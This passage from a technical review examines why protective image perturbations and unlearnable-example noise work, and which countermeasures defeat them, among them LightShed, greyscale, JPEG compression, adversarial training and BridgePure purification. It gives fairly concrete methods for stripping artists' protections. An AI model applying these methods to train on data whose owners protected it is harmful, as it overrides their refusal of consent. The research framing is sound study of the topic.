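LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, removes the perturbation more directly. As *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains, the trainer runs a public protection tool on ordinary pictures to get matching clean and protected versions. A network then learns from these pairs to extract the perturbation from a protected picture. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how LightShed uses the result. It measures the entropy of the extracted pattern, roughly how much information it contains, and flags the picture as protected if this is above a threshold. It then subtracts the pattern:

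cleaned picture = protected picture − estimated perturbation

According to Martin and colleagues, LightShed accurately reconstructs the perturbations of several tools, including Glaze and Nightshade, even when they are combined. This weakens the argument that having Nightshade detected is as good for the owner as not being scraped, because a trainer who can subtract the perturbation doesn't need to discard the image.

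Martin and colleagues also studied why such perturbations are so easy to recognise, by examining how a detection model represents protected pictures, which parts of a picture affect detection, and how the perturbation is spread across fine and coarse detail. They found that Glaze and Nightshade produce regular, low-entropy patterns that follow the content of the picture. Most of the added energy lies along the same directions as the picture's own dominant frequencies, which may be why people hardly notice it. Applying one tool after another made the pictures easier to detect, so artists who use both for extra safety may be helping detectors.

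In the detection model, protected pictures still grouped by content, with smaller groups for each kind of protection. Martin and colleagues infer that the tools deform a picture's features without moving it to a different meaning. This may still be compatible with feature collision, because the detection model's representation differs from the one that Glaze and Nightshade optimise against. A dog picture could be close to a cat in the generator's encoder and remain among the dogs in another model. The Nightshade experiments are consistent with this explanation, since the perturbations had little effect on the separate model that checks whether captions match the pictures.

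Martin and colleagues suggest perturbations that are less regular and vary more across the picture. These might be harder for LightShed to learn, but they might not survive if a trainer redraws the whole picture. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* uses FLUX, a general-purpose image model, to clean protected pictures without needing matching pairs of protected and clean pictures. In one of its case studies, this gave better accuracy and picture quality than INSIGHT, an earlier attack. The trainer does not need to know which tool the artist used.

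## What a model trained on protected data learns

An accuracy of 10% on clean test images doesn't show what the model has learned. It may have learned a faint linear pattern instead of the content of the images, in which case removing the pattern should restore accuracy. It may have learned real features but attached them to the wrong labels. If so, a small set of correctly labelled images should be enough to match those features to the right classes. Or its representations may have lost much of their information about clean images, and then correct labels should help little.

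### How easily a linear model can read the noise

Yu's linear-shortcut explanation rests on fitting a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. According to *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?*, the classifier correctly labelled 100% of the perturbations from error-minimising noise (EM), DeepConfuse, NTGA and class-targeted adversarial poisoning (AP), and 91.5% of those from untargeted AP, compared with 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The noise was still easy to fit when Yu replaced the surrogate's ReLU units, which make a network piecewise linear, with smooth ones, so the result does not depend on a piecewise linear surrogate.

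But the trainer's network never sees the noise by itself, so Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), fitted linear classifiers to both the noise and the perturbed images. Zhu, Yu and Gao, in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), also tested perturbed images, using a two-layer network as well as a linear classifier. The table gives training accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and its last two columns come from Zhu, Yu and Gao.

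| Training data | Noise alone, linear | Images, linear | Images, linear (repeat) | Images, two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | – | 53.9 | 46.5 | 57.3 |
| EM, sample-wise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| REM | 100 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 99.4 |
| Error-maximising (AP) | 100 | 62.4 | 80.5 | 98.5 |
| NTGA | 100 | 31.5 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| OPS | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| AR | 39.6 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 96.8 |

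With EM and OPS, a linear model can predict the label from the perturbed image. With AP and robust error-minimising noise (REM), it can predict the label from the noise alone, but much less accurately from the perturbed image. The two figures for NTGA-perturbed images contradict each other, and neither paper explains why.

Sample-wise noise also has a pattern shared within each class, which Huang and colleagues had not seen. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured the cosine similarity of pairs of perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. For sample-wise error-minimising noise, it averaged 0.12 within a class and 0.002 between classes. For NTGA, the averages were 0.78 and 0.23. Error-maximising noise had a much weaker shared pattern, averaging 0.025 within a class and 0.004 between classes.

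### A proof for random class-wise noise

Zhu, Yu and Gao also prove that one kind of protected dataset is linearly separable, pictures included. In their setting, each value of the noise pattern vₖ for class k is +ε or −ε with equal probability. Their classifier uses the noise patterns themselves as its weights, so its score for class k on a perturbed image of class y is

vₖ · (x + v_y) = vₖ · x + vₖ · v_y

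For the correct class, the second term is v_y · v_y, a sum of d squares, one per pixel value, each equal to ε², so it equals dε². For a wrong class, about half of the products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel out. The first term has random signs as well. As d grows, the correct class's advantage grows in proportion to d, while the random parts grow only in proportion to its square root, so the correct class eventually has the highest score on every image.

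With N images and C classes, the probability that the classifier gets every image right is at least

1 − NC( 2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32) )

For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, dε² is about 3, so the formula gives a number far below zero, which guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the images would have to be at least roughly 290 × 290 pixels for the guarantee to be meaningful. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested this directly by adding such noise to CIFAR-10, and the classifier labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly.

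When they varied the noise budget, a linear model could fit 76.6% of EM images at 1/255, 93.2% at 2/255 and 99.9% at 4/255, so the usual budget of 8/255 is well above what EM noise needs to make the data linearly separable. A linear model could fit only 78.5% of REM images at 8/255, yet REM noise still protects the data, so a protected dataset doesn't have to be linearly separable.

### Moving the noise onto another picture

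A network might ignore a pattern even if a linear model could use it. To check, Zhu, Yu and Gao added noise made for one class to clean images of another. This was the same kind of transplant test that Huang's and Wu's groups ran, but with more kinds of noise.

The networks almost always classified images by the noise. Their predictions matched the noise in 99.9% of cases for sample-wise EM, 99.8% for NTGA and 99.5% for AR, and matched the picture in less than 0.2%. When the noise was on a plain grey background with no picture, they predicted the noise's class in 100% of cases. Wu and colleagues had found only 49% for EM, but their EM noise was weaker, leaving clean accuracy at 19.6% compared with 10.0% here.

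This is the best evidence that networks use the noise as a shortcut, but Zhu, Yu and Gao did not include error-maximising noise. Liu and colleagues ran their own version of the test, shuffling the perturbations among the images. Networks followed the noise in 99.5% of cases for AR, 94% for LSP and about 89% for NTGA, but only 18% for REM. REM noise is perfectly separable on its own, so separability does not guarantee that a network will recognise the noise on a new picture. Perhaps REM noise works mainly in combination with the picture it was made for.

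### PIL: noise from a linear classifier

If a linear pattern is enough, a protector should not need a deep surrogate network. Liu and colleagues tested this with perturbation-induced linearization (PIL). They train a linear classifier f on clean images, then look for the δ that lowers

λ · CE( f(δ), y ) + (1 − λ) · KL( f(x − δ), uniform )

CE is the cross-entropy loss, KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ is 0.9. The first term makes the noise δ look like class y to the classifier. The second makes x − δ, the picture with δ subtracted, look equally like every class. The protector then releases x − δ, which contains the noise with its sign reversed.

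Suppose the classifier scores a photograph 1 point higher for "cat" than for "dog", and scores δ 3 points higher for "cat". The released picture is the photograph minus δ, so the linear classifier scores it 1 − 3 = −2, which favours "dog". To fit the label "cat", the trainer's network has to learn to associate −δ with "cat". Surveys list PIL as error-minimising because it lowers the loss on δ, but in this example the released picture contains less evidence for its correct class, as in AP. The classifier was also trained on real photographs. PIL's noise may therefore be both a linear shortcut and real features under wrong labels.

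PIL limited a ResNet-18 to 12.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and four other convolutional networks to between 14% and 20%. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, all five scored between 1.4% and 3.1%. In the shuffling test, the networks' predictions followed the noise 96% of the time. Like LSP, PIL shows that linear patterns are enough to protect data from ordinary training, but it doesn't show whether noise from deep surrogates works for the same reason.

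Liu and colleagues think protected data makes a deep network behave more like a linear one. They test this indirectly by attacking the trained network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is like PGD with a single step. The attack works best when the loss rises in a straight line, so they treat a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of greater linearity. A step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 points when half of the training images carried PIL noise, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained only on clean images. All eight methods they tested increased the drop at this step size, by between 10 and 25 points.

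However, a network that relies on faint patterns will be easy to fool with faint changes whether or not it is linear. AR noise had almost the largest effect of the eight, at 25.2 points, although a linear model can't detect it. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested linearity more directly. They blended two images and compared the network's output for the blend with the same blend of its outputs for the two images. For a linear network, these are equal. The mean squared difference was 0.0002 after training on class-wise EM images and 0.0189 after clean training. The gap is large, but a network with smaller outputs would also score lower, and they tested only one kind of noise.

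### Noise that is simple but not linear

AR noise is the main counterexample to the linear explanation. Its linear separability is 39.6%, lower than that of ordinary photographs, yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on AR images reached only 13.8% accuracy on clean images. They suggest that effective noise has to be simple but need not be linearly separable. The two-layer result in the first table supports this, as does the hand-built network that recognises AR noise with a few small filters.

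Zhu, Miao and colleagues raise another objection. If the shortcut is linear, they argue, it should work on linear models, but linear models trained on protected data do fairly well. They trained networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10, with these clean test accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Unperturbed | EM | REM | GUE | AP | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39.1 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 33.4 | not given | not given |
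| Two-layer, fully connected | 56.2 | 32.5 | 47.4 | 22.1 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 80.7 | 26.3 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 31.4 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.5 | 24.2 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 17.4 |

The linear model loses only five to seven points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhu, Miao and colleagues trained with random crops and flips. Zhu, Yu and Gao report that these easily destroy linear separability, so the linear model may have been unable to use the noise. A linear score is also the sum of the picture's contribution and the noise's. A clean image has no added noise, so the picture's contribution can still determine the answer.

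Neither AP nor AR noise hurts the two-layer network at all. This makes sense for AR, since a fully connected network has no small filters to slide across the image. The AP result is surprising, because Zhu, Yu and Gao's two-layer network fitted nearly all of their error-maximising images. The set-ups differ, but a network can apparently fit such images without losing accuracy on clean ones.

### Removing the linear pattern

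Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed a step that comes close to a direct test of the linear explanation. They call it orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the released images. For CIFAR-10 this gives ten weight vectors, one per class, each with 3,072 entries. If the noise is the best clue to the label, these vectors will look like the noise.
2. Turn the ten vectors into ten perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space, and collect them in a matrix Q.
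3. Replace each image x with x − QQᵀx, which has no component left along any of the ten directions.
4. Train the real network on the results.

In an example with two pixels and one direction, q = (0.6, 0.8), the image x = (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along q. Subtracting 2q = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along q is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A network trained on the result therefore can't use that direction.

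If a linear pattern causes the damage, accuracy should recover. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18.

| Training data | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 94.4 | 90.2 |
| EM, class-wise | 14.5 | 90.0 |
| LSP | 25.8 | 88.0 |
| OPS | 15.4 | 87.9 |
| NTGA | 40.8 | 82.2 |
| EM, sample-wise | 24.6 | 65.2 |
| REM | 26.9 | 25.8 |
| AP | 8.0 | 14.7 |
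| AR | 13.8 | 13.0 |

For class-wise EM, LSP and OPS, removing ten of the 3,072 directions undoes nearly all the harm, so the linear pattern was almost certainly the cause. The same removal undoes only part of the harm from sample-wise EM, so a linear pattern probably accounts for much of its effect but not all.

The failures with REM and AP are weaker evidence, because the linear classifier has to find the pattern in the perturbed images, where the image content partly hides it. In plots by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, the weights learned from AP, AR and REM images looked much like those learned from clean images, so the projection may have removed ordinary image content and left the noise in place. The AR result is also in dispute, because Zhu, Miao and colleagues got 84.7% with the same method. Their figures for EM, REM and NTGA are within seven points of those in the table, so something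 specific to AR must differ between the two experiments.

The step is also less suitable when there are many classes, because it removes one direction for each class. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy on unperturbed data from 74.1% to 26.8%.

### Useful features behind a bad last layer

A network with 10% accuracy may still compute useful features and combine them badly. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on protected data and saved it after every epoch. For each saved network, they froze everything except the last layer and fitted a new last layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. A network with random, untrained features reaches 36.0% accuracy this way, so only accuracy above that is evidence that training produced useful features.

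| Training data | Best accuracy with a new last layer | Gain over random features |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 70.0 | 34.0 |
| Random class-wise noise | 66.8 | 30.8 |
| AR | 58.7 | 22.8 |
| NTGA | 57.1 | 21.2 |
| OPS | 47.7 | 11.7 |
| LSP | 43.3 | 7.3 |
| REM | 41.0 | 5.1 |
| EM, sample-wise | 39.6 | 3.6 |
| EM, class-wise | 34.1 | −1.9 |

AP gave by far the best features on SVHN, where a new last layer reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 32.1% for random features and 26.8% for EM. With AP and NTGA, the features kept improving throughout training even while clean accuracy was poor. This is what we would expect if the network learns real features but attaches them to the wrong labels, because a new last layer can correct the labels. AP also stood out when Fowl and colleagues relabelled AP images and trained a fairly accurate network on them.

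With AR and random class-wise noise, by contrast, the features a network learns are useful in the first few epochs and then deteriorate. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, the network first learns some real content, which the synthetic noise then gradually corrupts. Zhu, Yu and Gao found the same pattern. By trying smaller learning rates and stopping training at the best point, they reached 65.7% accuracy with a ResNet-18 trained on AR images and 79.3% with random class-wise noise, but only 40.8% with sample-wise EM.

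How useful the learned features are depends on the architecture. With a GoogLeNet, AR and EM training left features seven to eight points worse than random ones. With a vision transformer, every method left features at least seven points better than random, and EM's were 12 points better. EM noise therefore doesn't always prevent a model from learning useful features, though it nearly does in a ResNet-18.

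Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that protected data may be less private than its owner believes. The test shows that the information is there, but the method is unattractive for a trainer. It needs 5,000 clean labelled images, and in earlier experiments a network trained from scratch on half that number reached 75%. The figures in the table are also the best over all epochs, and a trainer would need more clean images to identify the best epoch.

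### Measuring lost information

Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose an explanation meant to cover AR and AP as well as EM. They argue that protective noise works by reducing the mutual information between the representations of clean images and those of their perturbed versions. For two variables Z and Z′, mutual information is

I(Z; Z′) = average of ln[ p(z, z′) / ( p(z) p(z′) ) ]

where p(z, z′) is the probability of seeing the two values together. It measures how much knowing one variable reveals about the other. For two fair coins that land independently it is zero. If they always agree, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, and if they agree 80% of the time, it is 0.19. Here Z is the representation of a clean image and Z′ that of the same image with noise.

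Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with 512 entries. Zhu, Miao and colleagues therefore project the representations onto random lines, use a histogram to estimate the mutual information of the resulting single numbers, and average over 2,000 projections. They do this within each class and then average over the classes. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Clean test accuracy (%) | Mutual information | Loss compared with clean |
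|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 94.5 | 0.712 | – |
| Random noise | 94.1 | 0.675 | 0.038 |
| EM | 24.2 | 0.640 | 0.072 |
| NTGA | 23.1 | 0.613 | 0.100 |
| REM | 22.9 | 0.629 | 0.083 |
| AR | 17.4 | 0.562 | 0.150 |
| SEM | 14.8 | 0.575 | 0.138 |
| GUE | 12.0 | 0.590 | 0.123 |
| TUE | 11.3 | 0.609 | 0.103 |
| AP | 11.2 | 0.587 | 0.125 |
| MI-UE | 10.0 | 0.497 | 0.215 |

Every effective method reduces mutual information more than random noise does. The rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information is 0.78, where 1 would mean that both rank the methods identically. But this includes random noise, which is ineffective, and MI-UE, which Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed with this theory in mind. For the eight older methods alone, the correlation is 0.57, which could well be chance with so few methods. AR, for example, reduces mutual information the most of the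 eight but causes only the fourth-smallest loss of accuracy.

Three other estimators gave similar trends. All of them also started from random projections, so they are not fully independent checks.

Averaging within classes also leaves out the information that the clean representation contains about the class itself, which matters most for accuracy. The proof by Zhu, Miao and colleagues assumes that every representation belongs to exactly one class, which would make the missing information the same for all networks. That assumption is doubtful for a network that gets 90% of clean images wrong.

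### From mutual information to MI-UE

A protector who wanted to lower mutual information directly would have to estimate it at every step. Zhu, Miao and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about Z′ minus the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If the perturbed representations in each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud, this gives

I(Z; Z′) ≤ (d/2) ln(2πe) + ½ · (average over classes of ln det Σ_y) − H(Z′ | Z) + error

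where d is the length of the representation and Σ_y is the covariance matrix for class y. Its determinant is small when the cloud is tight. H(Z′ | Z) is the remaining uncertainty, and the error grows as the clouds become less Gaussian. (The theorem as printed adds H(Z′ | Z), but the proof subtracts it, which follows from the definition.) Pulling the representations of a class together therefore lowers the ceiling on mutual information, provided that the other terms stay put.

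Zhu, Miao and colleagues treat H(Z′ | Z) as constant once the method of making noise and the training algorithm are fixed. But a protector who is still adjusting the noise is changing Z′, and will probably change this term too. A classifier trained on clean images also normally pulls the images of each class together, which does no harm. Tight clustering is a problem only if the images are close together for a reason unrelated to their content.

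The resulting method, mutual information unlearnable examples (MI-UE), alternates between training a surrogate on the perturbed images and updating the noise. For each image, the main part of the noise loss is

ln( 1 + [sum over images of other classes of e^(s/τ)] / [sum over images of the same class of e^(s/τ)] )

where s is the cosine similarity of two perturbed images' representations and τ is 0.1. Lowering it makes images of the same class look alike to the surrogate and images of different classes look different. A smaller second part penalises the distance between representations.

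MI-UE reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.0% on CIFAR-10, 1.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.0% on the ImageNet subset, which is close to random guessing. It was almost as effective with half the usual budget, and it limited the two-layer network from the earlier table to 17.8%. After adversarial training at 6/255, accuracy was 45.6% with MI-UE and at least 77% with the other methods compared. When the similarity part of the loss was removed, accuracy after ordinary training was 51.7%, so much of the drop in accuracy depends on that part.

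This success provides little evidence about mutual information, because the loss neither computes it nor uses clean images. The loss rewards noise that makes all images of a class look alike, which can fairly be described as a shortcut. The shortcut is probably not linear, because a linear model trained on MI-UE images still reached 36.6% accuracy.

### Does losing information cause the damage?

Zhu, Miao and colleagues also argue theoretically that lower mutual information increases error on clean data. They derive an upper limit on this error that rises as mutual information falls, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher error. The derivation also assumes that the perturbed representation equals the clean one plus Gaussian noise, which is unlikely for carefully optimised noise.

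One experiment comes closest to an intervention by adding a penalty on mutual information to two older methods, EM and AP. With EM, mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534 and accuracy from 24.2% to 15.6%. With AP, mutual information fell from 0.587 to 0.518 and accuracy from 11.2% to 10.0%. This is better evidence than a correlation across methods, but the penalty also changes the noise in other ways. EM with the penalty also has less mutual information than plain AP but protects less well, which weakens the case that lower mutual information causes the protection.

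Adversarial training provides a clearer counterexample. After ordinary training on EM images, mutual information fell by 0.072 and accuracy by 70 points. After adversarial training at 8/255, mutual information fell by 0.073 but accuracy by only half a point. Part of the 0.073 drop comes from adversarial training itself, since random noise also reduces mutual information more under adversarial training (0.052) than under ordinary training (0.038). Even so, a network can lose as much information by this measure as one whose accuracy has collapsed and still classify clean images normally.

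The lower mutual information could also be an effect of the shortcut rather than a cause. A network that has learned to rely on the noise will represent an image differently once the noise is added, and this alone would lower the mutual information.

Unlearning experiments from May 2026 test more directly whether noise and content are separate in the network. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it forgets some of its training data. Making a model forget clean data also weakened the effect of several kinds of noise, but not of OPS. If the noise were always a separate pattern, forgetting the clean data should have left the noise's effect intact. Networks therefore seem to use some of the same features for the noise and the real content, as the wrong-label explanation would predict. OPS is a plausible exception because a single bright pixel has little in common with the content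 of photographs. It may also survive because it is such a strong signal that a damaged network can still use it.

### Which explanation fits which mechanism

Most of these tests used classifiers on CIFAR-10 and left out Fawkes and Glaze, so the table's entries for those two are inferred from how the methods work.

| Mechanism | Linear shortcut | Real features under wrong labels | Lost information |
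|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising: EM | Strong fit; networks follow the noise onto other pictures | Poor fit in a ResNet-18, better in a vision transformer | Small measured loss |
| Error-minimising: REM | Doubtful; the noise is separable, but networks rarely follow it onto other pictures | Poor fit | Small measured loss |
| Error-maximising: AP | Doubtful; the noise is separable, but projection hardly helps | Strong fit; relabelling and a new last layer both recover useful features | Moderate measured loss |
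| Error-maximising: NTGA | Good fit; transplants and projection both work | Partial fit; features improve during training | Moderate measured loss |
| Shortcut: LSP, OPS | Strong fit; projection restores about 88% accuracy | Weak fit | Not measured |
| Shortcut: AR | Poor fit; the pattern is simple but not linear | Poor fit; real features appear early, then deteriorate | Largest loss among the older methods |
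| Feature dissimilarity: EntF | Not tested | Plausible, because it mixes the features of different classes | Little loss in ordinary training, where it barely protects |
| Feature collision: Fawkes, Glaze | Unlikely; no pattern shared by all pictures | Plausible, because one person's name or style goes with another's features | Not measured |
| Pulling classes together: MI-UE | Doubtful; probably a shortcut, but not a linear one | Not tested | Largest measured loss, but not shown to be the cause |

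## Which countermeasures work against which mechanism

The simplest way to get around protective noise is to have enough unprotected data. Few collections consist entirely of protected pictures, so results for partly protected training sets matter more in practice than accuracy figures for fully protected ones.

### Mixing protected and clean data

Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise (EM) to random shares of CIFAR-10, then trained one ResNet-18 on the mixture and another on the clean part alone. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

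| Share protected | Clean part alone | Mixture, sample-wise EM | Mixture, class-wise EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95 | – | – |
| 20% | 93.75 | 94.38 | 94.24 |
| 40% | 92.56 | 93.10 | 92.99 |
| 60% | 89.77 | 91.90 | 91.10 |
| 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 | 87.23 |
| 100% | – | 19.93 | 16.42 |

When 80% of the images are protected, the model still reaches 87% accuracy, mostly because the 10,000 clean images are enough for 84.30% by themselves. The 40,000 protected images add less than three points, compared with the 10.7 points they would have added without noise. The noise therefore removed about three quarters of their value to the trainer, but it did not make the model any worse than if the owners had never posted the pictures.

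This fits the low-loss account of error-minimising noise. The protected images soon have little influence on the weights, so the network still has to learn the content of the clean images, and it uses that content at test time.

Protected images can lower accuracy when very few of the training images are clean. Autoregressive (AR) noise lowered it by 12 points when only 5% of the training set was clean. In their May 2026 comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of each class protected. The model reached 74.6% accuracy with sample-wise EM, 78.7% with the One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS), 81.6% with transferable unlearnable examples (TUE) and 82.8% with provably unlearnable examples (PUE). Accuracy was highest with TUE and PUE, even though both reduce it to 10% when they cover the whole training set. This may be because a network fits these two kinds of noise so easily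 that they barely interfere with what it learns from the clean images.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained these models without the protected images of one class at a time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points for EM and about half a point for the other three methods across the eight classes they report. So even at this level of coverage, a trainer who found and deleted some of the protected images would not improve the model's accuracy.

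Protection is much stronger when it covers a whole class. When Huang and colleagues added class-wise EM noise only to CIFAR-10's birds, the model misclassified almost all clean test pictures of birds but did not start to mistake other things for birds. Zhang and colleagues protected four of the ten classes with each of four methods. On clean test images from the protected classes, average accuracy was 4.5% for EM, 3.5% for PUE, 3.1% for OPS and 0.1% for TUE, while accuracy on the unprotected classes they report was at least 92.8%. The figures for the protected classes are below the 10% expected from guessing because the network has learned to associate those labels with noise, so it gives clean pictures one of the other labels.

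Owners can compute the noise on a different dataset from the one in which their pictures end up. Huang and colleagues computed error-minimising noise for ships in CIFAR-10, then added the ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. Early in training the network recognised about 60% of clean ships, but it later lost this ability. They suspect that ships share features with some of CIFAR-100's classes. A trainer who stopped early might therefore get a network that still recognises some clean ships.

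Protected text seems to remain more useful for training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, on sentiment and toxicity tasks after RegText had inserted words into the text. They compared it with a model fine-tuned on clean data and with one that had no training data for the three tasks they examined.

| Task | No data for the task | RegText data | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
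| 1 | 69.3 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 93.9 |

On the second task, RegText removed all the benefit of the data. On the first and third, training on the protected text still gave between a third and a half of the improvement from clean data. When Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the model forget the protected text, accuracy on the second and third tasks went up instead of down.

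### Greyscale, compression and augmentation

Liu, Zhao and Larson showed in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) that ordinary image compression can often undo protective noise, which researchers had thought only adversarial training could do. They converted training images to greyscale or saved them as low-quality JPEG files, then trained as usual. Across 12 protection methods, this restored average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73%, about 38 points higher than the best earlier image-processing method.

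The best countermeasure depends on the type of noise. Converting the training images to greyscale brought accuracy back above 90% for models trained on error-minimising noise (EM) or its robust version (REM), but left it below 10% for adversarial poisoning (AP). JPEG compression at quality 10 raised accuracy to about 84% for AP. It also worked on EM, though less well than greyscale.

Liu, Zhao and Larson attribute the difference to how much training the surrogate has had. Networks learn smooth, coarse patterns before fine ones. EM updates its noise while the surrogate has had little training, so the noise is mostly smooth patches of colour. AP uses a fully trained surrogate, which also responds to fine detail, so its noise looks more like grain.

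A short calculation shows why greyscale removes coloured noise. The usual conversion is

grey = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue

Suppose the noise adds 8 levels to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green. The grey value then changes by 8 × (0.299 − 0.587 + 0.114), or about −1.4 levels, so converting the image to greyscale removes over 80% of the change. If the noise adds 8 levels to all three colours, the grey value also rises by 8, and the conversion removes none of the change.

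JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Noise of 8 levels per pixel can change any one strength by at most 64. At quality 10, a standard encoder rounds the strengths of the brightness patterns to multiples of 80 for the coarsest and 255 for the finest. Rounding therefore usually removes a change of 64 in a fine pattern, but in a coarse pattern such a change can often move the rounded strength to the next multiple.

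The same arithmetic applies to shortcut patterns. AR noise is a fine chequered texture, which JPEG removes. Turning an OPS pixel from black to white spreads the change over all 64 patterns and alters each strength by no more than 64, so JPEG mostly erases it too. Greyscale does much less against OPS, since a pixel with an extreme colour usually still stands out in grey. Greyscale works well on the large, smooth coloured patches of LSP.

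Compression at quality 10 lowers accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 to about 85%. Adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 lowers it by roughly the same amount but takes far more computation. Converting the images to greyscale lowers it by only two or three points. A trainer who does not know which noise the images carry can try both compression and greyscale, and needs only a few clean labelled images to see which works better.

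A protector can design noise to withstand particular treatments. Zhang and colleagues list GrayAugs, an EM variant built to survive greyscale, and Segue, which uses a generator to make noise that withstands JPEG compression, augmentation and adversarial training. Liu, Zhao and Larson also tested noise designed to withstand their own treatments, and concluded that it was inadequate. The protector has to anticipate every treatment before releasing the data, because a trainer needs to find only one that works.

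Augmentation alone is less reliable. Huang and colleagues tried Fast AutoAugment, which combines rotations, cutouts and changes in contrast, brightness and sharpness. It raised accuracy to 42.70% for sample-wise EM but only to 22.89% for class-wise EM. When each image carried one of two separately generated class-wise patterns, the same augmentation raised accuracy to 56.20%. This is a weakness for owners who protect their pictures independently, because the trainer's collection would contain many different patterns for the same class.

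### Adversarial training

How well adversarial training works against the noise depends more on how far the noise moves the pixels than on the objective that produced it. Error-minimising noise (EM) lowers the loss and error-maximising noise (AP) raises it, but both lose nearly all their effect when adversarial training uses a radius of 4/255, half the usual noise budget.

OPS and the class-wise blur of CUDA still protect the data because they change some pixels by much more than that. The stable form of error-minimising noise (SEM) and entangled features (EntF) stay within the usual budget, and have an effect only because they were designed with this kind of training in mind.

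The trainer cannot keep increasing the radius. Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training at 16/255 or 24/255 has trouble converging even on small datasets. A protector who could use a budget of 24/255 or more would therefore be in a better position, but people might not be willing to post pictures with that much noise.

### Detection with a small network

Before choosing a countermeasure, the trainer may want to check whether the data carries protective noise. Zhu, Yu and Gao proposed training a very small network on the collected images and looking at its training accuracy. In their results, a two-layer network could fit nearly all protected images but not much more than half of the clean ones. A small network cannot memorise that many photographs, so very high training accuracy means that it is predicting the labels from something other than the images' content.

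The test even detects AR noise, although training on AR images did not reduce a similar network's accuracy on clean data. So noise can be easy to detect using a network whose accuracy it does not reduce.

The test gets harder when few of the images carry noise. If a network fits 99% of protected images and 57% of clean ones, it would fit about 65% of a collection in which 20% of the images are protected. Without a clean version of the collection to compare it with, the trainer could not tell whether it contained protected images or was just slightly easier to classify. One person's photographs among millions would not noticeably change the overall percentage, although the trainer could still test them against a few other classes.

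Zhu, Yu and Gao also built a countermeasure on the same idea. It combines strong augmentation with adversarial changes computed on a simple network instead of the full one. A simple network can then no longer easily pick up the noise, and the method needs much less computation than normal adversarial training.

### Removing the noise with a generative model

General-purpose purification, such as DiffPure, cleans a picture before training by adding enough random noise to hide the perturbation, then using a diffusion model to remove both. The trainer does not need to know how the protector made the perturbation. However, the noise also hides some real detail, which the model can only estimate.

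*BridgePure* (2024) avoids much of this guesswork by learning from examples. Many owners will protect their pictures with a public tool or web service, and a trainer can run some unprotected pictures through the same one. The trainer then has a clean and a protected version of each picture. A small number of these pairs is enough to train a model that removes the noise from other pictures of the same kind.

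The model is a diffusion bridge. Ordinary diffusion runs between a picture and pure noise, but a bridge runs between two pictures. In its simplest form, the point at time t is

xₜ = (1 − t) · clean + t · protected + σ √( t(1 − t) ) · z

where z is random noise and σ sets its strength. The random part is zero at both ends, so the path starts exactly at the clean picture and ends exactly at the protected one. The network learns to estimate the clean picture from any point along the way. To clean a new picture, the trainer starts at t = 1 and moves back to t = 0 in small steps.

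A trainer who has pairs of clean and protected pictures doesn't need a generative model against some kinds of noise. Subtracting the clean picture from the protected one in a single pair gives the class-wise noise, except at any pixels the protector had to clip. With OPS, the two pictures differ in a single pixel, and with CUDA, one pair should be enough to work out the class's filter. A bridge is more useful against sample-wise noise such as AP, because each picture has its own perturbation and the trainer has to learn how it depends on the picture.

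A leak of this kind depends on whether strangers can use the protection tool, and has little to do with what a classifier learns from the noise. A tool for the general public has to let strangers use it. A service could give each user a secret key that changes the noise, which would make pairs from one account less useful against another. But if the noise for different keys looked alike, a bridge might still learn to remove it.

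### Six methods under one set of tests

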